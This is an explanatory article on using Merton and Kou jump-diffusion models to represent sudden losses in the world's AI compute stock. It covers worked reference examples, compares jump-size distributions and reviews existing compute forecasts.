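# Jump-diffusion models of sudden drops in AI compute and capability growth

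## Smooth AI forecasts and the idea of a jump

A jump-diffusion is a mathematical model of a quantity that follows a trend with constant small fluctuations and occasional large, sudden changes. Robert Merton introduced the model to finance in 1976 to price options on shares whose prices can jump when important news arrives. Steven Kou later proposed a different distribution for the size of the jumps. The same mathematics can describe the computing power available for artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters mostly project it as a smooth curve, but it depends on a few suppliers and a few very large investors, and a war, an embargo or a crash could cut it abruptly.

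### Compute and capability

People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing performance. The compute stock, K(t), is the total computing power of the AI chips in use at time t.

A count of chips misses improvements in software. *GATE* (2025), the research group Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, therefore multiplies the raw compute stock by a measure of software efficiency to get effective compute. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The studies that Epoch AI draws on suggest that the raw compute needed for a given level of accuracy halves roughly every 9 to 16 months.

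Capability measures describe what the resulting systems can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into one score.

Forecasters relate both measures to the logarithm of compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, model the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, calibrated to a score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year at the time of writing, so each tenfold rise in training compute adds the same number of points. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports a similar pattern within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the logarithm of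 the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The paper's theory implies that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

Neither relationship describes what happens when compute falls. A trained model is a file, and it keeps its abilities as long as one copy survives. In GATE, developers can only add compute to the largest training run, so its size never shrinks. A loss of chips reduces the number of copies that can run and delays the next model. A downward jump should therefore be applied to the compute stock, and it affects capability mainly by delaying further gains.

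People draw these trends on a logarithmic scale because a quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year is about 98 times larger after five years, and on an ordinary chart the early years would be too close to the bottom axis to read. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so growth at a constant rate becomes a straight line. Its slope is the log drift, g, which for 2.5-fold growth is ln 2.5 = 0.916 a year. If a loss leaves a surviving fraction V of 0.5, the log jump is J = ln 0.5 = −0.693, whether the world had ten million or a hundred million H100-equivalents beforehand. Log jumps add, so two such losses total −1.386, which leaves a quarter of the original amount.

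### Chip sales and installed capacity

Epoch AI's growth figures can look inconsistent because some measure chip sales and others measure installed capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This October 2026 figure measures the flow of new capacity. The equivalent rate for 2023 was roughly sixfold. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

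Installed capacity has grown a little faster. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total compute capacity of all chips sold to date had risen 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the global stock tripled during 2025, while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives an older figure for total capacity of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, but that period includes the surge of 2023.

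These numbers are consistent. When the stock grows faster than sales, each year's sales make up a smaller share of the stock than the year before, so the stock's growth slows until it matches that of sales. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth should fall from threefold towards 2.5-fold, and so far it has. So g = 0.916 is a fair assumption for K(t), at least while sales keep growing at that rate.

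Growth rates for single companies or training runs would be the wrong input, because a company can outgrow the world total for years by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, roughly a fourfold rise each year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

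The distinction between sales and stock matters for shocks as well. An attack on data centres would cause a stock loss, in which installed chips disappear while factories keep working. A blockade of a chip-producing country would cause a production loss, in which installed chips keep running but fewer new ones arrive. A sudden drop in K(t) represents a stock loss, while a production loss shows up only gradually, as slower growth.

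### How current forecasts handle compute

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will automate coding, then AI research, and how quickly capability will rise afterwards. Compute is an input series, and the forecasters expect its growth to slow as the industry meets limits on chip production, investment and energy. They express uncertainty through Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with different parameter settings, so growth may be slower in one run than in another.

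Two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, then adjust the output by judgement. Lifland lengthens the forecast to account for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo mostly widens the range in both directions. Neither lists a war, a cut in chip supply or a market crash among the reasons. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues said explicitly that their forecasts are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. They give government intervention to slow AI down as an example of what this excludes, but read literally, the condition also excludes wars and crashes. They admit that their earlier supplementary materials implied they had adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, when some of them had not.

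The AI Futures Model may still be able to represent a shock. The blog posts summarise longer technical documentation, and the August version explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, partly so that users can study policies that reduce the available compute. Someone could presumably run it with a compute path that drops suddenly. Kokotajlo also raises something close to a jump process when he asks whether to model new paradigms as a percentage chance per year of changing the slope of the time-horizon trend. However, that would be a random change in a growth rate, and his example is a technical breakthrough.

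*GATE* has an explicit equation for the compute stock, which it labels Q:

dQ/dt = I × H − δQ

Here I is effective investment in new compute, H is the computing power that a dollar buys, and δ is the depreciation rate, for which Epoch AI cites estimates of around 30% a year. The model makes rapid expansion disproportionately expensive to reflect supply-chain bottlenecks. Every term acts continuously, so chips wear out or become obsolete at a steady rate, and no term can remove a large share of them in a week. GATE's optional uncertainty module concerns how much work a given amount of effective compute can automate. The paper discusses limitations such as data shortages, labour-market frictions and market structure, but does not mention wars, supply cuts or crashes. Users can study a slower path by capping training runs or taxing hardware.

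The compute forecast behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, is simpler. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The rate combines a 1.35-fold annual improvement in chip efficiency with a 1.65-fold annual increase in chip production. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit production through 2027, after which a shortage of wafers would slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year. Dean treats export controls as a marginal difficulty for Chinese firms. The forecast includes no war, supply cut or crash, even though reliance on a few suppliers leaves the projected growth exposed to disruption. By Dean's figures, TSMC has about 90% of its part of the supply chain and SK Hynix has about 60% of high-bandwidth memory.

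AI 2027 reports that some rounds of the tabletop exercises accompanying its scenario include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war, but its numerical compute forecast does not include these events. Work on slowdowns tends to treat a slowdown as a change of slope. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* lowers the growth rate of compute and calculates the resulting delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why growth might slow gradually: larger projects take longer to build, and investors prefer to see returns at each stage. Both are plausible accounts of the trend, but neither includes a sudden drop.

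### Three random processes

A jump-diffusion adds two kinds of randomness to the trend. The continuous kind is Brownian motion, W(t), a path that moves at every instant but never leaps. Over any interval of length h, its change follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance h, independently of everything that came before:

W(t + h) − W(t) ~ Normal(0, h)

The volatility, σ, sets the size of these movements. If we assume σ is 0.15, the logarithm of compute has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √5 = 0.335 after five years, and 95% of outcomes lie between about half and twice the median. Shipments vary far more. According to Epoch AI, the computing power Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But one company's quarterly shipments are a small part of the world's stock of compute, so a modest σ is reasonable.

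Shocks need a process that counts events. The Poisson process, N(t), does this for events that arrive at random with a constant average rate λ, the arrival rate. The probability of exactly n events in t years is:

P(N(t) = n) = exp(−λt) × (λt)ⁿ / n!

If λ = 0.05, a shock occurs once every twenty years on average. Over five years, λt is 0.25, and the chance of no shock is exp(−0.25), or 78%. The chance of exactly one shock is 19%, and the chance of two or more is slightly under 3%. The process is memoryless, so ten years without a shock don't change the chance of one in the eleventh.

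A Poisson process gives the dates of the shocks and leaves out their size. The compound Poisson process, X(t), attaches a random size to each event and adds the sizes up:

X(t) = J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N(t)

Each J is the log jump from one shock, and X(t), the sum of these jumps, is zero until the first shock arrives. Merton's equation adds this sum to the trend and the Brownian motion.

### Why a wider error band is not enough

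Drawing a wider band around the smooth curve doesn't fully account for shocks. Suppose every shock destroys exactly half of the compute stock, with g, σ and λ as above. Over five years, the jumps add about as much variance as the Brownian motion does. A process without jumps can have the same mean and variance in logarithms if the drift is slightly lower and σ is raised from 0.15 to 0.216. The two models then give five-year forecasts with the same centre and width, but quite different odds for particular outcomes. "Trend" in the table means uninterrupted growth of 2.5-fold a year.

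| Outcome | With jumps | Wider band, no jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is below a quarter of trend after five years | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Compute is above twice trend after five years | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Compute falls by 40% or more in a given month | 0.4% | Effectively zero |

The wider band is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, so it makes large gains more likely as well as large falls. Jumps that only go down make the distribution lopsided. The difference is larger in the monthly row, where a 40% fall happens in about one month out of 240 with jumps. Without them, it would take a movement of more than nine standard deviations, because Brownian motion covers the distance in small steps.

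Much of the spread in a model like that of the AI Futures Project comes from uncertainty about its parameters, and more years of data should narrow it. Years without a shock do not remove the risk of one in the same way. If the true λ is 0.05, the chance of at least one shock next year is still about 5% after a decade without any.

As of December 2026, a literature search found no published takeoff model (a model of how quickly AI improves once it speeds up its own development) that adds a downward Merton or Kou jump process to a compute trend. Some simulations include random jumps or lost compute in other forms. The percentages in the table are illustrative because, although the growth rate is based on data, the jump arrival rate and the size of the loss are placeholders.

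## Merton's model applied to a compute trend

### The problem Merton was solving

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its value. They showed that an investor can copy the option's payoff by holding a mix of the share and riskless debt and adjusting it continuously as the share price moves. If the copy always works, the option has to cost the same as the copy, or someone could make a riskless profit from the difference.

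Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, pointed out that a trader can copy an option's payoff by adjusting a portfolio of shares and borrowing only if the share price moves in small steps. If a share falls 30% on one announcement, the trader has no time to adjust the portfolio. Merton thought such falls did happen, partly because studies of share prices had found far more outliers than Black and Scholes's assumed distribution predicts.

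Merton therefore split price changes into two kinds. "Normal" changes come from causes such as a temporary imbalance between supply and demand or a shift in the economic outlook, and each one moves the price only slightly. "Abnormal" changes come from important news about a company or its industry, such as an oil discovery or a lost lawsuit, which arrives at separate moments. He used Brownian motion for the normal changes and a Poisson process with random jump sizes for the abnormal ones.

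Merton's split between small, continual changes and rare jumps suits compute fairly well. Late shipments, construction delays and poor production runs each change the world total slightly, while a war could remove a large part of it at once. But total compute jumps only when chips stop working, whereas a share price jumps as soon as buyers revise their expectations.

### The equation term by term

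With the compute stock K in place of the share price, and the surviving fraction V in place of Merton's Y, the equation is:

dK/K = (α − λE(V − 1)) dt + σ dW + (V − 1) dN

The left side is the proportional change in compute over a very short time, dt. On the right:

- α is the growth rate of expected compute, with the effect of shocks included.
- λE(V − 1) is the average proportional change that shocks cause in a year. E stands for an average over all the possible values of V. Subtracting this term is the compensator.
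- σ dW is the normal part, the small continuous movements.
- (V − 1) dN is the abnormal part. dN is zero except at the moment of a shock, when it equals one and compute changes by the proportion V − 1. If half the chips survive, that is −0.5.

Privault's *Stochastic Calculus for Jump Processes* explains that the proportion at a shock applies to the value just before the shock. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents just before a shock with V = 0.5, 20 million remain, however many there were at the start of the year.

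Merton also assumes that shocks arrive independently at a constant rate, that jump sizes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the shocks are independent of the Brownian motion. For compute, this would mean that an attack is no more likely after a year of unusually fast growth, which is debatable if rival states react to each other's progress.

### From the equation to log compute

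Between shocks dN is zero, and compute follows ordinary Brownian growth. Switching to logarithms requires one correction, because fluctuations reduce compound growth. If compute rises 15% above trend and then falls 15%, it ends at 97.75% of where it started. The loss in the logarithm is about 0.011 per step, which is close to σ²/2 when σ is 0.15. Itô's lemma, the version of the chain rule that applies to random processes, gives the exact result:

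d ln K = (α − λE(V − 1) − σ²/2) dt + σ dW

Everything in the brackets is constant, and together it makes up the log drift, g. When a shock hits, K is multiplied by V, so ln K changes by J = ln V. Adding up the continuous changes and the jumps from time 0 to time t gives:

ln K(t) = ln K(0) + gt + σW(t) + J₁ + … + J_N(t)

The course notes *Jump-Diffusion SDE* derive the same form for a share price, with the riskless interest rate in place of α. That substitution is specific to option pricing. A compute forecast that borrows the finance formula needs α restored, or it will predict that compute grows at about the riskless interest rate.

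Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so K(t) is the shock-free path multiplied by V₁, V₂ and so on. The dates of the shocks therefore have no effect on the final value. A halving in year one leaves the same compute at the end of year five as a halving in year four, because growth resumes at its old rate from the lower level and compute never returns to its earlier trend. This is a strong assumption about recovery, and probably wrong if the chip factories survive.

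### A mixture of normal distributions

Nobody knows in advance how many shocks will occur, but the number has to be whole. Suppose it is n. In the special case that Merton worked out in most detail, V is lognormal, which means that each log jump J follows a normal distribution. Call its mean μ and its standard deviation s. The Brownian part is normal too, and a sum of independent normal variables is normal, so for a given n:

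ln K(t) ~ Normal(ln K(0) + gt + nμ, σ²t + ns²)

The full forecast combines these distributions, each weighted by the Poisson probability of that many shocks.

A reference example makes this concrete. It keeps the earlier values of g, σ and λ (0.916, 0.15 and 0.05) but lets the size of the loss vary: log jumps have a mean of −0.693 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The median shock then destroys half the compute stock, and about two-thirds of shocks leave between 37% and 67% of it. Over five years the parts of the mixture are:

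| Shocks in five years | Probability | Median compute, as a multiple of the start | Standard deviation of log compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 98 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 19.5% | 49 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 24 | 0.54 |
| 3 or more | 0.2% | 12 or less | 0.62 or more |

The combined distribution has its main peak near 98-fold growth and a long left tail. Each extra shock halves the centre and widens the range, because the size of each loss is uncertain. When jump sizes are lognormal, Merton prices options the same way, by calculating a Black–Scholes value for each possible number of jumps and averaging the values with Poisson weights.

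With lognormal jump sizes, about 1% of the "shocks" in the example have V above one, so they increase the compute stock. Share prices can jump upwards on good news, but a war would not suddenly increase the number of chips. Other distributions avoid this problem.

### The compensator

Merton keeps the average return, α, the same when he adds jumps. He also wants the unexpected part of price movements to average zero, in line with the theory that markets already reflect what is known. If jumps are losses on average, E(V − 1) is negative, and subtracting it raises the drift. The share price then grows slightly faster between jumps, which makes up for the occasional fall.

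In the reference example, the average surviving fraction is 0.523, slightly above the median of 0.5 because a lognormal distribution has a longer upper tail. The compensator is therefore 0.05 × (0.523 − 1) = −0.024, and subtracting it adds 0.024 a year to the drift.

No market mechanism raises compute growth in normal times to offset sudden drops. For example, nobody builds extra chip factories in peacetime to keep average growth unchanged despite wars. Whether a forecaster should compensate for drops depends entirely on whether the measured trend already includes their effect.

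Economists who study disasters distinguish between the two growth rates. Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, model an economy whose capital stock grows with small continuous fluctuations and loses a random fraction whenever a shock arrives. Their equation is close to the one for K, but uses different notation and treats investment explicitly. They define one expected growth rate conditional on no jumps and another that includes jumps, which is lower by λE(1 − V). Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, models the logarithm of output as the sum of a steady drift, normal noise and rare drops. His model has no compensator, so a higher chance of disaster lowers average growth.

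An AI forecaster can err by compensating the drift for shocks when it isn't needed, or by failing to compensate when it is. If the trend of 0.916 comes from years without a shock, it is the log drift g and goes into the model unchanged. Average log growth is then 0.916 + 0.05 × (−0.693) = 0.881 a year. If the forecaster compensates anyway, the drift rises to 0.951 and the average returns to 0.916. Shocks still widen the range of outcomes, but they no longer pull average log growth below the trend.

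Suppose instead that the trend is 0.881 and comes from a very long record in which shocks occurred at their usual rate. The forecaster now needs to compensate by raising the drift between shocks to 0.916. Using 0.881 as the drift and then adding jumps counts every shock twice and gives an average of 0.847. Over five years, leaving the shocks out makes the forecast of the typical level of compute 19% too high, and counting them twice makes it 16% too low.

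These corrections use 0.035, the average log loss per year. Merton's compensator would give 0.024, because it preserves the average level of the price. A trend line fitted to a logarithmic chart describes the average of the logarithm, so the matching correction is λE(J). With Merton's compensator, average log growth would be about 0.011 a year below the fitted line.

Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold annual growth covers 2024 to 2026, when the world's compute stock grew throughout and nothing came close to halving it. So 0.916 (ln 2.5) is the growth rate between shocks and needs no compensation for jumps. It already reflects ordinary setbacks such as late shipments and construction delays. The arrival rate should count only events too large to have appeared in the data, because smaller ones would be counted twice.

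A short record is not enough to determine the long-run average. With λ = 0.05, the chance of going two and a half years without a shock is 88%. If one halving had occurred in that period, measured growth would have been about 0.64 a year, or 1.9-fold, far below the true average of 0.881. The most sensible approach is to estimate growth from shock-free years and add the shocks separately.

### What does not carry over from option pricing

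The random process carries over to compute, because it is only a description of how a quantity moves. The pricing argument does not.

Merton showed that no mix of shares and debt can remove the risk of a jump. An option's value is a curved function of the share price, while a portfolio's value is a straight-line function of the prices of its parts. An investor can match the slope of the curve, which is enough for small movements, but after a large jump the two values differ. Someone who sells options and hedges them with the Black–Scholes method earns slightly more than expected most of the time, then takes a large loss when the price jumps. Merton adds that these losses do not come from underestimating the variance, and that no finite variance estimate would have protected the seller. Drawing a wider error band around a compute forecast has the same problem.

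To get a price anyway, Merton assumed that jumps affect single companies and are uncorrelated with the market. An investor with many hedged positions in different companies then faces many small, unrelated jump risks that average out, so investors would demand no extra return for bearing them. He knew of no empirical studies of this assumption and proposed testing it by checking whether well-diversified portfolios also jump.

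By 1990 several studies had found jumps in diversified portfolios. *General Equilibrium Pricing of Options on the Market Portfolio with Discontinuous Returns* (Naik and Lee, 1990) cites three of them and examines options on the whole market, where Merton's assumption must fail because investors cannot diversify away a jump in the market itself. In its model, a representative investor dislikes risk and lives off total dividends, which occasionally jump. Option prices therefore include a premium for risk.

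The premium is large even when the jumps are modest. With one jump every four years on average and a standard deviation of 5% in jump size, it is about 18% of the price of a put option (the right to sell) with an exercise price equal to the current market level. With one jump a year and a standard deviation of 15%, it rises to about 24%. Both figures combine jump risk and ordinary risk, and assume one particular attitude to risk.

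Naik and Lee also tested whether a hedger could cope with jumps by assuming a higher volatility, which is the same approach as widening the band. In their example with frequent, large jumps, the chance of having to add more than 1% of the portfolio's initial value when a jump hit was at least 31% with the ordinary volatility. Raising the volatility to include the variance of the jumps reduced that figure only to 30%. The higher volatility produced a small, steady flow of extra cash that was unrelated to the timing or size of the jumps.

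The world's compute stock is much more like the whole market than like one share. A fire at one data centre is the sort of risk Merton had in mind. It can matter a great deal to the owner, but it barely changes the global total, so it belongs in σ. A shock that halves K(t) affects the total by definition, and spreading chips across companies does not remove it. A model of a single AI company would need both company-specific and global jumps.

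Forecasting compute requires the actual probability of a shock, but not a hedge, a riskless portfolio or a view on whether investors can diversify. Option prices combine the probability of a shock with a premium for risk, so the λ that fits an option formula to market prices can be higher than the actual rate of shocks.

### The reference example over five years

The expected number of shocks in five years is λt = 0.25, and each one lowers the logarithm of compute by 0.693 on average. Expected log growth over the five years is therefore 5 × 0.916 − 0.25 × 0.693 = 4.41, or about 0.881 a year.

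For the variance, Privault shows that a compound Poisson process contributes λt times the average of the squared jump, E(J²). It is easy to use the variance of the jump sizes by mistake, which would give zero if every shock destroyed exactly half of the stock. Even then the number of shocks would be uncertain. Since E(J²) = μ² + s², the total is:

Var(ln K(5)) = σ²t + λt(μ² + s²) = 0.1125 + 0.25 × (0.480 + 0.090) = 0.1125 + 0.1426 = 0.255

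Jumps account for 0.1426 of the total variance of 0.255, or 56%. Most of that comes from uncertainty about whether a shock will happen. Uncertainty about its size contributes only 0.0225, about 9% of the total variance.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is zero for a normal distribution and negative when the longer tail is on the left. The formula in *Jump-Diffusion SDE* divides λt(μ³ + 3μs²) by the variance raised to the power 1.5, which here gives −0.130 / 0.129 = −1.01.

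| After five years | Without jumps | With jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Average log growth per year | 0.916 | 0.881 |
| Median compute, as a multiple of the start | 98 | 88 |
| Mean compute, as a multiple of the start | 103 | 92 |
| Variance of log compute | 0.113 | 0.255 |
| Skewness of log compute | 0 | −1.01 |
| Chance that compute is below half of trend | 1.9% | 13.6% |

Shocks reduce growth only slightly. Median compute after five years is 88 times the starting level, or 2.45-fold growth a year, compared with 2.5-fold on the uninterrupted trend. The median falls so little because 78% of the possible futures contain no shock. But the chance of having less than half the compute that the trend predicts rises about sevenfold, so someone who looked only at average growth could easily conclude that shocks don't matter.

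A smooth forecast also tends to look good in hindsight. Most five-year periods contain no shock, and in those periods a forecaster who leaves out shocks does slightly better than one who allows for them. Merton noticed the same pattern among option sellers, who appear to make excess profits during quiet periods.

The 56% share does not depend on the horizon, since both parts of the variance grow in proportion to time. It does depend heavily on the assumed values of λ and σ. Jumps supply 34% of the variance with λ = 0.02 and 72% with λ = 0.10. Doubling σ to 0.30 while keeping λ at 0.05 lowers the share to 24%. Both σ and λ are placeholders, so this split between ordinary fluctuations and shocks is not an estimate for the real world.

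Skewness does shrink as the horizon lengthens, in inverse proportion to its square root, from −2.26 over one year to −1.01 over five and −0.50 over twenty. A longer period includes more shocks, so the distribution of their sum is closer to normal. A normal approximation is therefore least accurate over the next year or two, the period that matters most for many AI forecasts.

### Simulating the model

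The solution for ln K(t) makes simulation easy, because its random parts are independent and a program can draw each one separately. To simulate compute at a single future date:

1. Draw the number of shocks, n, from a Poisson distribution with mean λt.
2. Draw n separate log jumps from a normal distribution with mean −0.693 and standard deviation 0.3, and add them up. If n is zero, the sum is zero.
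3. Draw one value, Z, from a standard normal distribution.
4. Calculate ln K(t) = ln K(0) + gt + σ√t × Z + the sum of the jumps, and take the exponential.
5. Repeat many times.

This needs no time steps, so the only error comes from the limited number of runs. With the reference values and t = 5, the simulated log growth should have a mean near 4.41, a variance near 0.255 and a skewness near −1. With 100,000 runs, the standard error of the mean is about 0.0016. Only about 26 in every 1,000 runs contain two or more shocks, so estimating the worst outcomes accurately takes more runs than estimating the centre of the distribution.

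Answering some questions, such as when compute first reaches a given level, requires simulating the whole path, including the times of the shocks. Privault describes several ways to generate these times. One is to draw the waiting times between shocks from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, which is 20 years here, and stop when their total passes the horizon. Another is to draw n as above and place the n shocks uniformly at random over the period. The program can simulate the Brownian part in monthly steps with a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(1/12) = 0.043, adding each log jump in the month its shock occurs.

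A cruder method gives each month a probability of λ/12, or about 0.4%, of containing a shock. It ignores the possibility of two shocks in the same month, which is negligible at this rate. This version is the easiest to modify because the probability can change from month to month, for instance if a forecaster thinks the risk of war rises as AI becomes more powerful.

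## The choice of jump-size distribution

Merton's equation works with any distribution of jump sizes. The reference example uses a normal distribution, which keeps the mathematics easy but turns a few shocks into gains and makes very large losses almost impossible. Only about one shock in 25 million destroys more than 90% of the compute stock. Assuming instead that every shock destroys exactly half of the stock removes the gains but rules out any single loss larger than half.

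### Kou's double exponential distribution

*A Jump-Diffusion Model for Option Pricing* (Kou, 2002) kept the trend, the Brownian motion and the Poisson arrivals but changed the distribution of jump sizes. Kou wanted to explain two patterns that the Black–Scholes model misses. Share returns have a higher peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, so very small and very large movements are both more common than the model predicts. Option prices also imply different volatilities at different exercise prices, which traders call the volatility smile.

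The new distribution consists of two exponential curves placed back to back at zero. Its density for a log jump of size y is:

f(y) = p × η₁ × exp(−η₁y) if y ≥ 0

f(y) = q × η₂ × exp(η₂y) if y < 0

Here p is the probability that a jump goes up, and q = 1 − p is the probability that it goes down. The average upward log jump is 1/η₁ and the average downward one is 1/η₂, so a larger η means smaller jumps. To give downward jumps an average log loss of 0.693, η₂ must be 1/0.693 = 1.443.

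The model also needs η₁ to be greater than 1. The compensator in Merton's equation contains E(V), the average of the surviving fraction, which under Kou's distribution is:

E(V) = p × η₁/(η₁ − 1) + q × η₂/(η₂ + 1)

The first term averages exp(y) over the upward jumps. As y increases, exp(y) grows while the density shrinks at the rate η₁, so the average is finite only if η₁ > 1. Otherwise, the expected price after a jump is infinite and the compensator is undefined. Upward log jumps must therefore average less than 1, which is rarely a problem for shares. Downward jumps need no such condition because V cannot fall below zero.

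### Whether compute can jump upwards

For raw compute, the probability p of an upward jump should be zero, because operators add chips one data centre at a time over many months. Emergency investment after a war would pay for more factories and chips, and growth would speed up as they arrived, which is a change in the drift. Such investment would also follow a loss, whereas Kou's model draws upward jumps independently of earlier events.

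The case for upward jumps is stronger for effective compute, which includes software efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular innovations and compared the compute needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations made training less than twice as efficient. But replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer accounts for an estimated 352-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute, and a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, accounts for another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the efficiency gain the study reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale.

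The efficiency gain from the Transformer grows with the amount of compute. It was about eightfold at an easy accuracy target in the experiments, 29-fold at a harder one, and about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, though the larger figures are extrapolations from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Part of the improvement therefore arrived gradually as training runs grew, even though a record dominated by two large steps looks like a jump process. If the pattern holds, a loss of chips that forced developers to train smaller models would also reduce software efficiency, so effective compute would fall by more than raw compute.

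Gains this large also violate Kou's condition that η₁ be greater than 1. The natural logarithms of 77 and 3.7 are 4.3 and 1.3. If upward jumps in the logarithm of effective compute averaged either value, η₁ would be below 1 and the expected level of effective compute would be infinite. A forecaster who wants to include breakthroughs would need to cap their size or use only medians and probabilities.

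*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, assumes that breakthroughs will not cause jumps of this kind. It expects no large discontinuous jumps in general capabilities as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase gradually. It puts no limit on the speed of progress in calendar time, because AI may accelerate research. A model based on this view would represent fast progress with a higher drift and keep p at zero. But the strategy relies on this as a working assumption so that developers can test safety methods step by step, and the assumption does not cover sudden falls in the inputs.

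### Exponential losses

Setting p to zero leaves a one-sided exponential distribution with a single parameter, η. The log loss, −J, exceeds any positive number x with probability exp(−ηx). The surviving fraction V is below v exactly when the log loss is above −ln v, so:

P(V < v) = exp(η × ln v) = v^η

With η = 1.443, a shock has a 37% chance (0.5^1.443) of destroying more than half of the stock and a 3.6% chance (0.1^1.443) of destroying more than 90% of it.

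The exponential distribution is memoryless in size, much as the Poisson process is memoryless in time. If a shock has already destroyed half of the world's chips, the chance that it will destroy more than half of the remainder is 37%, the same as the initial chance that it would destroy more than half of the total. This could describe a war that is equally likely to escalate at every stage. Under the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of losing more than half of the remainder is only 2%, so losses rarely exceed three quarters.

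The table compares distributions with the same mean log loss, 0.693. It includes a second normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.693 to match the exponential's.

| Result of one shock | Fixed loss | Normal, s.d. 0.3 | Normal, s.d. 0.693 | One-sided exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Chance of losing over 75% | 0 | 1.0% | 16% | 14% |
| Chance of losing over 90% | 0 | Effectively zero | 1.0% | 3.6% |
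| Chance of losing under 10%, or gaining | 0 | 2.5% | 20% | 14% |
| Chance of gaining | 0 | 1.0% | 16% | 0 |

Much of the gap between the exponential and the first normal distribution comes from their different spreads. Widening the normal distribution raises the chance of losing over 90% from almost nothing to 1%, but it also makes one shock in six increase the compute stock. The exponential allows a wide range of losses but no gains, which is the better reason for choosing it.

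After five years, average log growth is essentially the same 0.881 a year under all of these distributions, because it depends only on the mean log jump. The chance of a severe shortfall is not the same:

| After five years | Fixed loss | Normal, s.d. 0.3 | One-sided exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of log compute | 0.233 | 0.255 | 0.353 |
| Skewness of log compute | −0.74 | −1.01 | −2.38 |
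| Chance that compute is below half of trend | 13.8% | 13.6% | 11.5% |
| Chance that compute is below a tenth of trend | 0.07% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

In the reference example, the exponential distribution makes a moderate shortfall slightly less likely than the normal distribution does, but it makes a shortfall of over 90% about six times as likely. Someone planning for an ordinary setback could use either distribution, but the choice matters a great deal when asking whether AI development might stall for years.

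These figures also depend on what "losing half on average" means. An exponential with a mean log loss of 0.693 has a median loss of only 38%. A median loss of half requires η = 1, which makes V uniform between zero and one. The chance of losing more than 90% is then 10%, nearly three times as high as with a mean log loss of 0.693.

The exponential's density is highest at zero, so 14% of shocks destroy less than a tenth of the stock, and the volatility σ already covers disturbances of that size. A simple remedy is to set a minimum loss of 10% and apply the exponential to the log loss beyond it. If the mean log loss stays at 0.693, η becomes 1.70 and the chance of losing over 90% falls to 2.4%.

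The exponential distribution has no maximum loss. Its constant chance of escalation seems plausible for a regional war until the war has destroyed everything in the region, but it may overstate the risk of larger losses. The world's AI chips sit in many countries, so destroying 99% of them would probably take a global catastrophe.

### Evidence from the destruction of capital

The economists Pindyck and Wang use the same distribution in their model of shocks to the capital stock, where losses are permanent and the log loss is exponentially distributed. They infer the parameter η, which they call α, from financial markets rather than from a collection of historical disasters.

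Their method uses the variance, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index between 1947 and 2008. In the model, the value of firms moves in step with the capital stock, so these three measurements determine the volatility (σ = 0.136), the arrival rate (λ = 0.734) and α (23.17). A shock therefore arrives about every 1.4 years and destroys 4.1% of capital on average. The loss is at least 10% in 8.7% of shocks, at least 15% in 2.3% and at least 20% in 0.6%.

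Most of these shocks are ordinary setbacks, but they arrive often enough that a large one is likely over several decades. Pindyck and Wang estimate a 1.7% chance each year of a single shock destroying at least 15% of the capital stock, or 57% over fifty years.

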